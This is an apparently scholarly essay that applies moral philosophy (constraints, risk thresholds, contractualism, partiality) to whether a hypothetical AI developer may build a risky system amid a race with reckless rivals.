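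Robert Nozick raised the same puzzle in 1974. One can avoid it by counting rights violations among the bad outcomes to minimise, a view he called a "utilitarianism of rights". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies this view as still a form of consequentialism, and under it Hurley's agent should go ahead.

The surgeon's case is easier for a defender of constraints, who can say that killings are worse than other deaths, because the five patients would die of illness. That answer doesn't help when the five would be murdered. If D's rivals are reckless, D is in the harder kind of case, since its reason for risking a wrongful catastrophe is to make another one less likely.

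Kamm's reply starts from the status of the victims. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, everyone, including the five, would have the status of someone who may be killed for that purpose. If it is impermissible, all six have a higher status, which she calls inviolability. The five keep that status even if the murderers kill them, because it depends on what others may do to them, not on what actually happens to them. Bruns (2021) develops a similar account and argues that deontology no longer looks paradoxical once we see it as an agent-neutral theory that puts people's moral standing above what might happen to them. Shelly Kagan objected that if the killing were permissible, people would gain a different status, saveability, because others would be allowed to do more to save them. Kamm therefore has to explain why inviolability matters more than saveability.

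Her reply only partly fits D's case. Inviolability is most clearly at stake when an agent sacrifices one person for the sake of others, whereas D would expose everyone to its system to lower the risk each of them faces. The reply also changes the meaning of *w*. On her account, D would refuse to build because of the standing of the people at risk, not because it cares more about its own acts than about a rival's.

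Nagel looked instead at the relation between agent and victim, which Thomas (1997) also connects with constraints in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel held that someone who aims to harm another person, even as a means to something good, lets evil guide the action, and that the victim has a special complaint against that person. This is little help to a critic of building, because D doesn't aim at a catastrophe as an end or as a means.

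Others appeal to the agent's responsibility for their own conduct. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, but Abe is responsible for his own promise in a way that he isn't for theirs, so he has reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. This reply applies to D whether or not D intends harm, and it is the most natural basis for setting *w* above 1.

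### Clean hands

A person who lets two wrongs happen rather than commit one can seem to care mainly about keeping a clean record. In his 1976 essay *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, Bernard Williams replied that this charge is fair when someone's attention has shifted from the people affected to his own virtue. But someone may refuse to kill because of what killing would do to the victim, without thinking about his own record, so the refusal alone doesn't show that he is self-indulgent.

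D can test its motives by imagining that it could sell its project to a new company, whose system would carry the same 10% risk, while the other rivals' risk stayed at 5%. If D counted the buyer's catastrophe like any rival's, selling would score 15, which is better than pausing at 20 and, for any *w* above 1, better than building. Yet everyone would face the same danger as if D had built the system itself. If D were happy with this solution, it would be worried about who would be held responsible for the catastrophe.

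A developer that cared about its part in the deaths would also object to the sale, since it would be supplying the means. It could give the buyer's 10 points a separate weight for enabling harm, and if that weight were above 1.5, selling would score worse than pausing. The weight *w* therefore doesn't distinguish concern for victims from concern for reputation, and how D treats the harm it enables is better evidence.

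### Recasting constraints as rankings

The formula assumes that one outcome can rank differently for different people. Amartya Sen proposed this in 1982, comparing it to how a view depends on where the viewer stands. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective. Similarly, a death may be worse from the position of the person who causes it than from that of someone who only hears of it. Thomas accepts part of this but thinks Sen conflated two ideas, since being the author of an act is not just another viewpoint on it.

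Later philosophers turned the idea into a general method, known as consequentializing. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) takes whatever a theory says makes acts right or wrong and uses it to rank outcomes. If breaking promises is wrong, each agent ranks outcomes in which they themselves break a promise lower. Portmore thinks this works for any plausible theory. James Dreier agrees, and concludes that consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories that give the same verdicts differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar recasts his own non-consequentialist theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain, and the formula with *w* does the same for D.

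Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, doubts that agent-relative rankings can explain why an act is right. Everest looks different from the south because a different pattern of light reaches the eye, but nothing similar explains how a boy's broken leg could be morally worse from his father's position than from a neighbour's. Even if it could be, Regan asks why the father should act on his own ranking when the neighbour's is equally valid. He admits that this argument is weaker than his others. D could answer that agents have a special responsibility for what they do, but then that responsibility explains why D should pause, and the ranking only reflects it.

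Mark Schroeder objects that "better relative to me" has no clear meaning. A review of Portmore's later book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem. If I minimise the murders I commit, the result may not be better overall, because others may commit more. It may not be better for me either, because I might be tortured for refusing to kill. Portmore avoids the phrase by ranking outcomes according to what each agent has most reason to prefer. This makes sense of a parent's preference for her own child's safety over a stranger's. But Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, notes that the agent-relative approach gives up impartiality, which is part of what makes consequentialism attractive.

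D can still use *w* to work out what its commitments imply. But these objections mean that the formula can't justify those commitments, so D needs an independent reason for setting *w* above 1.

### What a bystander should hope

On the usual view, only the agent has reason to prefer keeping the constraint. A bystander has no particular stake in Abe's promise and should hope that Abe breaks it so that two others keep theirs. Kieran Setiya disputes this in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018). *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) reports his view that if you shouldn't harm one person to benefit others, in general you shouldn't want other people to do it either. Everyone then has the same preference, which makes it agent-neutral.

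*Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) also argues that bystanders should hope the agent keeps the constraint, but as part of an argument that constraints trivialise killing. Suppose five murderers are each about to kill a different person. An agent kills a sixth person to stop them, and either succeeds, so only one person dies, or fails, so all six die. Failure is worse than success by five lives. If everyone should also think success is worse than standing by while the five die, then failure must be worse than standing by, by more than five lives. Yet failure involves only one more killing than standing by. An agent who gives great weight to her own killings can accept this. It is much harder to see why a bystander should think that one more murder matters more than saving five people.

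Even Setiya allows some agent-relativity. As *Consequentializing Constraints* points out, he thinks that, other things being equal, each of us should prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves. The paper also finds his wider view implausible, partly because of what that view implies when an agent could break a constraint once to avoid breaking it more often later.

Setiya's principle applies to D only if building is already impermissible, so an observer can't use it to decide whether building is permissible. If building is impermissible, the principle implies that people should hope for a pause that raises their own chance of being killed from 15% to 20%. The principle is easier to accept when the people who would benefit from the wrongful act are strangers.

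### How regulators, citizens and rivals rank the outcomes

If Setiya is wrong, other people have no reason to share the extra weight that D puts on its own acts. Suppose D gives double weight to a catastrophe it causes, and a single rival, responsible for all the remaining risk, gives double weight to one that it causes.

| Who is ranking | If D builds | If D pauses | Hopes that D |
|---|---|---|---|
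| D | 20 + 5 = 25 | 20 | Pauses |
| A citizen or regulator | 10 + 5 = 15 | 20 | Builds |
| The rival | 10 + 10 = 20 | 40 | Builds |

D's own ranking implies that it ought to pause, while everyone else hopes that it continues. As long as the rival is building, it has a moral reason to want D to build too, though it might still welcome a pause for commercial reasons. If the rival cared so much about not causing a catastrophe, it would do better to stop as well.

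Regan noticed that this makes honest advice difficult. If D asks the rival what to do, the rival has reason, by its own ranking, to answer "build", even though it knows that D ought to pause by D's own ranking. If they shared an agent-neutral ranking and agreed about the risks, both would want D to do the same thing.

Agent-relative rankings can also leave everyone worse off by their own standards, as Regan shows with two fathers who each favour their own child. Suppose two developers each pose a 10% risk of catastrophe. Each has a safety team that can cut its own company's risk by 4 percentage points or, because an outsider spots different faults, the other company's by 6. If each developer counts its own catastrophe double, it values the 4-point cut at 8 and prefers it to the 6-point cut. Both teams therefore work on their own company's risk, and each risk falls to 6%. If the teams had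 swapped companies, each risk would have fallen to 4%. Swapping is better by each developer's own ranking, because it gives a weighted total risk of 12 instead of 18.

D and an observer can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose D's system carried a 20% risk, making the total risk 25% if D built and 20% if it paused. A citizen would hope that D paused. But suppose D had promised several governments to watch its rivals' systems and thought that breaking this promise would be very serious, while doubting that doing harm is much worse than allowing it. With *e* at 2 and *w* at 1.2, building would score 29 and pausing 35, so D would think it had to keep building.

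Some disagreements of this kind are only about probabilities. A regulator may hope that D stops because it thinks D has underestimated the danger of its own system, and the two could settle this by sharing test results. But if they disagree about *w*, sharing evidence won't settle it, because they could accept every figure in the example and still want different things.

Unlike D, a regulator can also try to stop every developer at once, in which case the 20% is no longer the relevant comparison. If it orders D alone to stop, it has to consider its own part in the harm that may follow. The extra weight D puts on its own acts gives the regulator no reason to issue that order. If D pauses because of that weight, it can't tell the public that it is making them safer, since it estimates that pausing raises their risk by five points.

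## Applying a rule against harm when the harm is only probable

A constraint against killing forbids D from releasing a system that D knows will kill people, but it doesn't settle whether D may build one that has a 10% chance of killing people. If D builds it, there is a 90% chance that D kills no one, though D would still have put everyone in danger.

D has to choose before it knows how its system will behave, so any useful rule must be based on D's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which. Most people would say she should prescribe drug A, even though she knows one of the other two would work better.

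A constraint can take account of probability in several ways, which give different answers in the example:

| Version of the constraint | May D build? |
|---|---|
| Forbid any risk of killing | No, and D may do hardly anything else either |
| Forbid any risk above a fixed limit, such as 1% | No, because D's system carries a 10% risk |
| Multiply the seriousness of killing by its probability | Yes, if the weight *w* on D's own catastrophe is below 1.5 |
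| Forbid whatever someone could reasonably reject beforehand | Perhaps, because building lowers everyone's risk |

### A fixed limit

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a dilemma that a probability limit would avoid. A constraint that forbids every act that might break it forbids almost everything, since even a car journey might kill someone, but one that forbids only acts certain to break it permits almost everything, since few outcomes are certain. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist moral theories can give enough guidance about risk if people ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty.

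The limit can't be the same for every harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, imagine a button that brings you a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the limit, of killing one person. You then learn that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You clearly need to reconsider, but under a single limit you could still press it. If the limit were 1% for one death and fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about one in 800 billion for the death of everyone, and no developer could show that its system met that standard.

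A different problem arises when someone takes several risks that are each below the limit. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises it with a case in which two skiers are about to set off avalanches. Each skier threatens ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. Shooting a skier is permissible if he means to kill and impermissible if he is innocent. To use invented numbers, suppose the limit on the chance of shooting an innocent person is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84%, so you may not shoot both, even though each shooting is permissible on its own.

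The problem matters to developers because they release systems in series. Suppose the limit is 1%, and D plans twenty releases, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each release is within the limit, but the chance that all twenty are safe is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%. The series therefore carries a risk of about 9.5%, which is nearly the 10% that D may not take in one step.

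The result also depends on how D groups its releases. Two together carry a risk of just under 1% and pass, while three carry about 1.5% and fail. D could get almost any project past the limit by dividing it finely enough. D would also never have to stop under the limit, because after nineteen safe releases the twentieth still adds only 0.5%.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 by stressing that deontology is concerned with individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if he is innocent, and the limit applies to that claim. The 7.84% figure is the chance that at least one of the two is wrongly shot, and a pair has no claim of its own. On this view you may shoot both, so the inconsistency disappears.

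This reply works for the skiers because each shot endangers a different person. But D's twenty releases all endanger the same people, so each person faces a 9.5% risk from D. If the limit protects individuals, D has to add up the risks it imposes on each of them across all its releases. Even then, a limit on each developer would not protect people from the combined risk of many developers. Twenty companies with one release each would impose the same 9.5% risk on everyone, though none of them would exceed 0.5%. Only a regulator that limited the total risk could prevent this.

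### Multiplying a constraint by a probability

Seth Lazar's ranking of outcomes sets no level at which a risk suddenly becomes forbidden. As MacAskill and Mogensen explain, the agent averages the outcomes' values, weighted by probability, much as the formula with *w* does for D. Even a small risk therefore counts for a little.

This solves the problem of the twenty releases. Suppose the benefit of each release outweighs 0.5% of the badness of a catastrophe. If the benefits add up, those of all twenty releases together outweigh 10% of that badness, while the series carries only a 9.5% risk of catastrophe. So if each release is permissible, the whole series is too, and D gains nothing by dividing its project.

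A constraint that is very serious when harm is certain can become far too strict when we multiply its seriousness by a small probability of breaking it. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, supposes that you may not break a certain constraint even to save a million lives. You can now save ten thousand people by an act that is probably innocent, but a few morally sensitive people believe the constraint forbids it, and you think there is a 1% chance that they are right. If breaking the constraint is worse than losing a million lives, a 1% chance of breaking it is worse than losing ten thousand, so you would have to let the ten thousand die.

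Pruss's 1% concerns whether the constraint exists, whereas D is unsure whether its system will kill, but the arithmetic is the same. If D gave its own catastrophe a million times the weight of a rival's, it could build its system only if the risk from that system were below about one in seven million, even though building it would reduce the risk from rivals by 15 percentage points.

Tenenbaum objects to multiplying a constraint by a probability at all. An investor multiplies returns by probabilities because she wants as much money as possible. But someone who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful isn't trying to minimise total disrespect, so it is unclear what the product would measure. A risk of showing disrespect might not be disrespectful at all, or might not be disrespectful in proportion to the size of the risk.

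Tenenbaum thinks probability matters. In one of his examples, a driver could save days by taking a truck across farmland where children often run about, too short to be seen from the cab. The driver may not do this, even if the truck is carrying food to people in a famine. At harvest time, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, so the driver is very confident that the field is empty and should cross it if the food might otherwise arrive too late. On his view, the lower risk makes this a different kind of act, because it no longer seriously endangers the children. The driver still can't guarantee their safety, but respect for people might not require a guarantee.

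Tenenbaum also thinks that a tiny change in risk can't by itself make an impermissible act permissible. Suppose you can shoot an attacker only by endangering a bystander who is running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further away from her makes you very slightly less likely to hit her. On the multiplicative model, there must be some point at which a shift that small makes the shot permissible, which he finds implausible. But a long series of tiny changes can turn a deadly shot into a safe one, so he has to explain how the shot ever becomes permissible. He suggests that its permissibility may be indeterminate in borderline cases, or may depend on which other options are available.

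D doesn't need an exact border to know that a 10% chance of killing nearly everyone is serious endangerment, and so is a 5% chance. Tenenbaum's view therefore seems to count strongly against building, whatever D's precise estimates. But in both of his examples, the agent endangers some people for the sake of others. The children in the field don't benefit from the famine relief, and the bystander gains nothing from the attacker's death.

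### When the same people are at risk either way

Suppose the children in the field are among the starving, and the truck is carrying the food they need. If the driver takes the road, each child has a 20% chance of starving. If the driver crosses the field, each has a 10% chance of dying under the truck and a 5% chance of starving. A parent might well want the driver to cross the field.

D is in this driver's position. Largely the same people are at risk whether it builds or pauses, and building lowers the risk to each of them. D would not be sacrificing anyone for others. (The captive Jim shoots also loses nothing by Jim's choice, since he would die anyway, but most people whom D's system killed would otherwise have lived.)

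A small difference in probability is also harder to ignore when the same people are at risk either way. Tenenbaum imagines a rescuer who can reach only one of two groups of drowning people. The chance of arriving in time is 98% for one group and 97% for the other. He thinks the rescuer may toss a coin, which gives each group a fair chance. D has no second group to be fair to, so it can't use fairness as a reason to ignore the five-point difference.

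David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, list circumstances in which people sometimes regard harming others as permissible, including when the person harmed consents and when a minor harm prevents a worse harm to the same person. D's case resembles the second, except that death is not a minor harm. They define harming someone as making them worse off than they would have been without your intervention. Under this definition, building would harm anyone whom D's system killed and who would have survived a pause, even though building would have improved that person's prospects beforehand.

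Contractualism, the moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, gives a reason to care about those prospects. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, contractualists disagree about whether people's objections should be based on their prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out (the ex ante view) or on what finally happens to them (the ex post view).

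Johann Frick defends an ex ante view, and D could use it as follows:

1. If D pauses, each person faces a 20% chance of being killed.
2. If D builds, each person faces a 15% chance.
3. Nobody's prospects are worse if D builds, so nobody can object to building on the basis of their prospects.
4. Everyone can object to pausing, because it raises their risk by five points.
5. A principle that permits building is therefore one that nobody could reasonably reject.

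An ex post view helps D less. A person killed by D's system and a person killed by a rival's system after a pause each have as strong an objection as anyone could have, so a contractualist would need either the probabilities or the difference between doing and allowing to decide between their objections.

Suikkanen says that ex post views give counterintuitive answers about socially useful risks, and that ex ante views make irrelevant information about people's identities morally important. Suppose a vaccine will kill one child in a million. An ex ante view may permit it while nobody knows which child will die, but forbid it once somebody learns the child's name, although one child dies either way. This problem hardly affects D, because a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone and there is no unlucky individual to identify.

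MacAskill and Mogensen have a stronger objection, based on a case from Frances Kamm. A community is considering an ambulance whose AI will stop it from braking for a pedestrian if running them over is necessary to save a larger number of passengers. Everyone in town is equally likely to walk on the roads and to need medical help, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen think the community would still be wrong to use it. If they are right, improving everyone's prospects isn't always enough to justify doing harm.

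One reply is that the AI stands in for a human driver, who would not be allowed to run over the pedestrian either. The paper answers that the ambulance would be just as objectionable if the law required all vehicles to drive themselves, so nobody thought of the AI as a substitute for a person.

When the ambulance kills the pedestrian, its passengers live because the pedestrian dies, whereas if D's system kills nearly everyone, no second group survives as a result. So someone could object to the ambulance because it sacrifices one person for others, and still allow D to build the system. Someone who objects to the ambulance simply because it does harm would have to object to D's system as well.

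Health screening is a closer comparison in some respects. Screening people without symptoms leads to some needless diagnoses and treatments, which harm some of the people it is meant to help. *“First, do no harm”?* explores the objection that screening programmes are impermissible even when effective. The paper proposes an approach to the ethics of risk that justifies concern with people's absolute prospects before the event. That concern would also be relevant to D's public, since a 15% chance of death is a terrible prospect even though 20% is worse.

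Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles about risk amount to adding up harms and benefits under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct. D's case can't settle this dispute because everyone in it faces the same risks, so adding up the expected deaths gives the same result as considering each person's prospects. But considering each person separately does show that nobody's prospects are made worse to achieve the lower total.

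### Who could still object

#### People who haven't consented

Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that in all major forms of technological risk analysis, analysts multiply the probability of a bad event by its badness. The result is the same whether the people exposed chose the risk or someone forced it on them. Hansson has proposed elsewhere that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

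Suppose an operation carries a 15% risk of death, and leaving the disease untreated carries a 20% risk. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who needs treatment at once, but has to ask a patient who is awake. If the patient refuses, the surgeon can't operate, even if the refusal is unreasonable. The people at risk from D are like the patient who is awake. D could at least put its plans to governments or other representative bodies, but in the example it hasn't.

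The comparison with surgery fails if D needs everyone's consent. A patient who refuses an operation mainly affects her own chances, whereas one person with a veto over D would keep the risk at 20% for eight billion others. D can therefore argue that a risk everyone must share shouldn't require each individual's consent. This argument would justify seeking consent from a legislature instead of every citizen, but it wouldn't justify acting without any consent.

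#### People who gain less

In the example, building lowers everyone's risk by the same five percentage points, but people may lose different amounts of life. Suppose, as in the earlier timing calculation, that pausing would delay a catastrophe by two years compared with building. Building is then better for someone with 40 years left to live, but someone with five years left loses an average of 0.75 years if D builds (15% of 5) and 0.6 years if D pauses (20% of 3). Pausing is better for anyone with less than eight years left, the point at which the two losses are equal, so building no longer improves everyone's prospects.

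D's shareholders would gain profits as well as safety. That alone gives other people no complaint, since they are safer too. But they can object if D has passed over a better option. For example, D might be able to halve the risk from its own system by spending some of its profits, which would bring the total risk down to 10%. People could then reasonably reject a principle that let D build at 15% and keep the money.

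#### Future people

People who don't yet exist can't consent, and it is hard even to compare their prospects. Whether D builds or pauses will affect when people meet and have children, and so which children are born. Many of those born after a pause would never have existed if D had built, so none of them could say that the pause had raised or lowered their risk.

A contractualist might set future people aside and base the argument for building on those alive now. If D instead considers the chance that there will be future people at all, building is still favoured, because the probability that nearly everyone survives is 85% if D builds and 80% if it pauses. Future people change the result only if the two options differ in some other way, such as if building today's systems would leave later generations with dangers that a pause would have avoided.

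#### People who doubt the numbers

The argument from everyone's prospects relies on D's own estimates and has a margin of only five percentage points. If the risk from D's system were 15% rather than 10%, the total risk from building would be 20% and nobody would gain. A citizen who puts the risk from D's system at 18% will think that building raises her total risk from 20% to 23%. She can reasonably object, unless D shows her evidence that its estimate is better than hers.

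Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour pausing. Suppose the risk from D's system could be anything between 5% and 20%, with every value equally likely. The average is 12.5%, so building carries an average total risk of 17.5%, which is below 20%. But there is a one in three chance that building makes people less safe.

A contractualist also has to consider the principle behind D's choice, which might be that any developer may build if it believes that doing so lowers the total risk. If three developers each think they are much safer than the other two, this principle permits all of them to build, although they can't all be right. People could reasonably reject it in favour of a principle that required an independent body to check the developers' risk estimates.

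### Threshold deontology

If none of this shows that building falls outside the constraint, D might argue, as a threshold deontologist could, that too much is at stake for the constraint to hold. With eight billion people, the expected deaths in the example are:

| | From D's system | From rivals' systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D builds | 800 million | 400 million | 1.2 billion |
| D pauses | 0 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |

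If D builds, the expected deaths from D's own act are therefore 800 million, but total expected deaths fall by 400 million. Whether this passes a threshold depends on what the threshold measures.

If the threshold is a number of lives, D almost certainly passes, because few people who accept such a threshold would set it above 400 million. But a number that seems high in ordinary cases is very low when everyone is at risk. Lowering the total risk by 0.0125 percentage points would meet a threshold of one million lives. A developer could then build a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone if it believed that this lowered the total risk from 41% to 40.9%. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely, so the constraint would stop almost no one who wanted to build.

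The threshold could instead be a ratio of benefit to harm. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that killing one person to save billions is permissible because the benefit is large enough in proportion to the harm, but that taking one person's organs to save three is not. If D builds, it prevents 1.2 billion expected deaths from rivals' systems and brings about 800 million, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, which is also the break-even value of *w*. This is lower than the five to one that most people reject in the surgeon case, and D would reach five to one only if it cut its own system's risk to 3%. Building can therefore be permissible under one kind of threshold and forbidden under the other, given the same figures.

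The expected number of deaths also doesn't show how unlikely D is to save anyone. The actual outcome will be either almost no deaths or almost eight billion, and there is at least a 65% chance that no catastrophe would happen whatever D did. A threshold deontologist has to decide whether a small chance of saving everyone can override a constraint, as the certainty of saving 400 million people could.

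Critics of threshold deontology object that any exact threshold is arbitrary and leads to strange results. Suppose a constraint against killing gives way when a thousand lives are at stake. You may then kill one person to save a thousand others, but not to save 999. If a lifeguard rescues one of the thousand first, you must let the other 999 die, even though you would have been allowed to save them if the lifeguard had done nothing.

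A vague threshold avoids an exact number, but somewhere in the vague range, having fewer people in danger would still mean that more of them die. A constraint that weakened gradually would avoid this too, but it would work much like a weight and would no longer be the firm rule that made people think killing differs from other harms.

Thresholds are also a problem in a race. The more reckless D's rivals are, the more lives depend on D building AI, and the more easily D passes the threshold. If D's own work helped make its rivals dangerous, D would be permitted to endanger people because of a danger it had helped create.

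### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the ordinary constraint on doing harm has an absurd result even outside such emergencies. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which person is born. That person will affect many others. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Eventually, the drive will lead to some deaths and prevent others.

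They compare this with rolling a pair of magic dice. If the total is below average, the roll saves a life; otherwise it kills someone. You get a dollar for rolling. Most people who accept a constraint on doing harm would say that you may not roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing.

Driving to the supermarket is similar. Unforeseeable deaths are as likely if you stay at home as if you drive, but if you drive, you will have caused them. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, you have more reason to stay at home. The unforeseeable benefits of driving don't cancel this reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in explaining the argument, doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. The same reasoning applies to almost everything people do, so the argument implies that they should try to do as little as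 possible. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this conclusion and take it as a reason to doubt the usual constraints on doing harm.

The obvious reply is that constraints cover only foreseeable harm. A commenter on *Mogensen and MacAskill, The Paralysis Argument*, a forum discussion of the paper, suspects that most non-consequentialists would limit constraints to the foreseeable effects on each person. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable can't be a fixed probability, for the reason they gave with the button. But a 10% chance of killing nearly everyone must count as foreseeable wherever the line is, so a critic of building can limit the constraint to foreseeable harm and still apply it to D. The paralysis argument may be a reason to doubt that constraints cover the remote effects of driving to the shops, but it doesn't show that D may ignore a danger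 it has already estimated.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept a very demanding duty to help others, focused on the long-term future. People could then escape paralysis by acting to improve that future, since they could do enough good to outweigh the harm. Under this solution, D would focus on how likely a catastrophe is rather than on who causes it, which favours building if the example's numbers are right.

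Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, tries to keep the constraint by defending the view that if someone's behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. Driving to the supermarket doesn't make any particular person more likely to be harmed in the distant future, so the constraint adds nothing to the case for staying at home.

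Unruh's principle doesn't distinguish between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm, and building seems to meet its condition because it lowers everyone's risk. D's reason not to cause a catastrophe would then be no stronger than its reason not to allow one, and *w* would be 1. But the ambulance also lowers everyone's risk, so anyone who accepts the principle has to either accept the ambulance or explain what is wrong with it.

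Applying the principle to D also depends on which risk people have a claim against. By D's estimates, building lowers each person's total risk of being killed by an AI system but raises their risk of being killed by D's system from zero to 10%. If people's rights protect them against each agent separately, the lower total doesn't remove their claim against D. Even if only the total matters, the condition holds only if D's estimates are roughly right. If building raises the total above the 20% people would otherwise face, the constraint against doing harm applies to D in full.

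## Deciding whether one's own nation or company may count for more

So far D has counted everyone's death equally, wherever they live and whoever employs them. People who defend building AI often take a less impartial view, which comes down to "better us than them". The phrase can express three kinds of partiality:

- Partiality about who suffers gives more weight to harm that falls on one's own compatriots or colleagues.
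- Partiality about who causes the harm treats a catastrophe differently if one's own side brings it about.
- Partiality about who holds power afterwards prefers one's own side to be dominant in a world where people survive.

The second kind does not support the phrase, because a developer that puts extra weight on its own acts would prefer a catastrophe caused by a rival to one it caused itself.

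Public statements about winning the AI race are mostly about power. The United States government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". They also report that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Amodei made a similar point in his September 2026 essay. None of these statements implies that American deaths matter more than Chinese ones. They reflect a fear that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else, and that an authoritarian state would use this power to abolish free elections and make its rule permanent.

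When a company says "better us than them" of a competitor, it often means that its own system would be less dangerous. That is a factual claim, and its truth does not depend on whether the speaker favors the company.

### What people owe their compatriots

Most people think parents may favour their own children, and most condemn favouring one's own race. In *The justification of national partiality*, Thomas Hurka asks which of these is more like favouring one's own nation. According to Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Hurka answers that people may favour those with whom they share a history of doing good or suffering evil, and that their reasons are stronger the more they have interacted and the more good they have produced. Most compatriots never meet, which weakens their claims on each other, but having built schools and courts together would strengthen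 those claims.

Miller (2005) argues in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* that special duties arise within groups that are valuable in themselves and do not rest on injustice. He thinks nations qualify, partly because a shared identity makes democracy and social justice easier to achieve. But he weighs these duties against human rights and fair dealing with outsiders.

In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan doubts that a common culture can create such duties, since some compatriots don't share the nation's values and many foreigners do. He relies instead on fair play and gratitude. People who benefit from their compatriots' cooperation owe them something in return, and also owe something to the nation that gave them their language and institutions. They have a duty to help preserve those institutions, which is presumably a reason to resist foreign domination.

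How much partiality is permissible depends on the act it is meant to justify. McMahan holds that parents may buy their own child an expensive present even if the money would do more good elsewhere, and that they may save their own child rather than two strangers. But they may not kill an innocent child to get organs for two of their own children. He expects partiality toward compatriots to be more restricted, because nationality is a weaker basis for partiality than family.

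A government may therefore offer a new medicine to its own citizens first, but it is much less free to endanger foreigners for its citizens' sake. McMahan is strictest about harm used as a means, whereas a catastrophe from D's system would be a side effect. But he thinks partiality already counts for less when someone causes harm than when they fail to prevent it.

A company has even weaker grounds than a nation for favouring its own people. Davis argues that some relationships give people reasons to favour each other only in certain matters. For example, I have reason to promote a colleague's interests in the work we share, but not his athletic or domestic interests. On this account, D may favour its own staff when sharing out profits, but it has no reason to put their survival above a stranger's.

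Davis thinks national partiality has similar limits, but that war falls within them. People might therefore be justified in favouring compatriots in war even if they may not do so in a trolley case. A supporter of racing could say that preventing conquest by AI is close enough to war. But Davis adds that reasons for partiality often apply only when people act through a particular institution. For national defence that institution is the state, so a private company can't simply assume that it may do what its government may.

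### Why extra weight on compatriots cancels

If the feared outcome is extinction, partiality about who suffers doesn't change how D ranks building and pausing. Suppose D's country has 400 million of the world's eight billion people, and D counts each compatriot's death as ten deaths. Extinction then counts as 4 billion deaths at home and 7.6 billion abroad, or 11.6 billion in total. With a 15% chance of extinction if D builds and a 20% chance if it pauses, the expected totals are 1.74 billion and 2.32 billion. Without the extra weight, they would be 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion. The weighting raises both by 45%, so building is still better by the same proportion.

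A citizen of a rival country who gave her compatriots ten times the weight would also rank building first. The weight on compatriots doesn't affect how much D must care about its own acts before it prefers to pause. The break-even value of *w* is still 1.5, because the same people die whichever system kills them.

The cancellation has two limits. First, partiality widens the gap between the options from 400 million deaths to a weighted 580 million, which could matter if D were comparing the gap with something partiality doesn't change, such as the cost of building or a threshold fixed at a number of lives. Second, a catastrophe might leave a few survivors, and who they were might differ between D's system and a rival's. But if a million compatriots survived D's system and a million foreigners survived a rival's, the difference would be far too small to outweigh five percentage points of risk.

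### When the fear is a rival's dominance

Domination doesn't cancel in this way, because it matters who dominates whom. In the original example, building already carries the lower risk of extinction, so fear of foreign domination would only strengthen the case for building. To see how partiality could reverse a ranking, suppose D's system carried a 20% risk, making the total risk 25% if D builds and 20% if it pauses. Suppose also that building makes D's state more likely to end up dominant, and that extinction has a badness of 100.

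| | D builds | D pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 25% | 20% |
| D's state dominates | 40% | 10% |
| A rival state dominates | 10% | 40% |
| Nobody dominates | 25% | 30% |
| Expected badness if either state's dominance counts as 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Expected badness if the rival's counts as 30 and D's state's as 0 | 28 | 32 |

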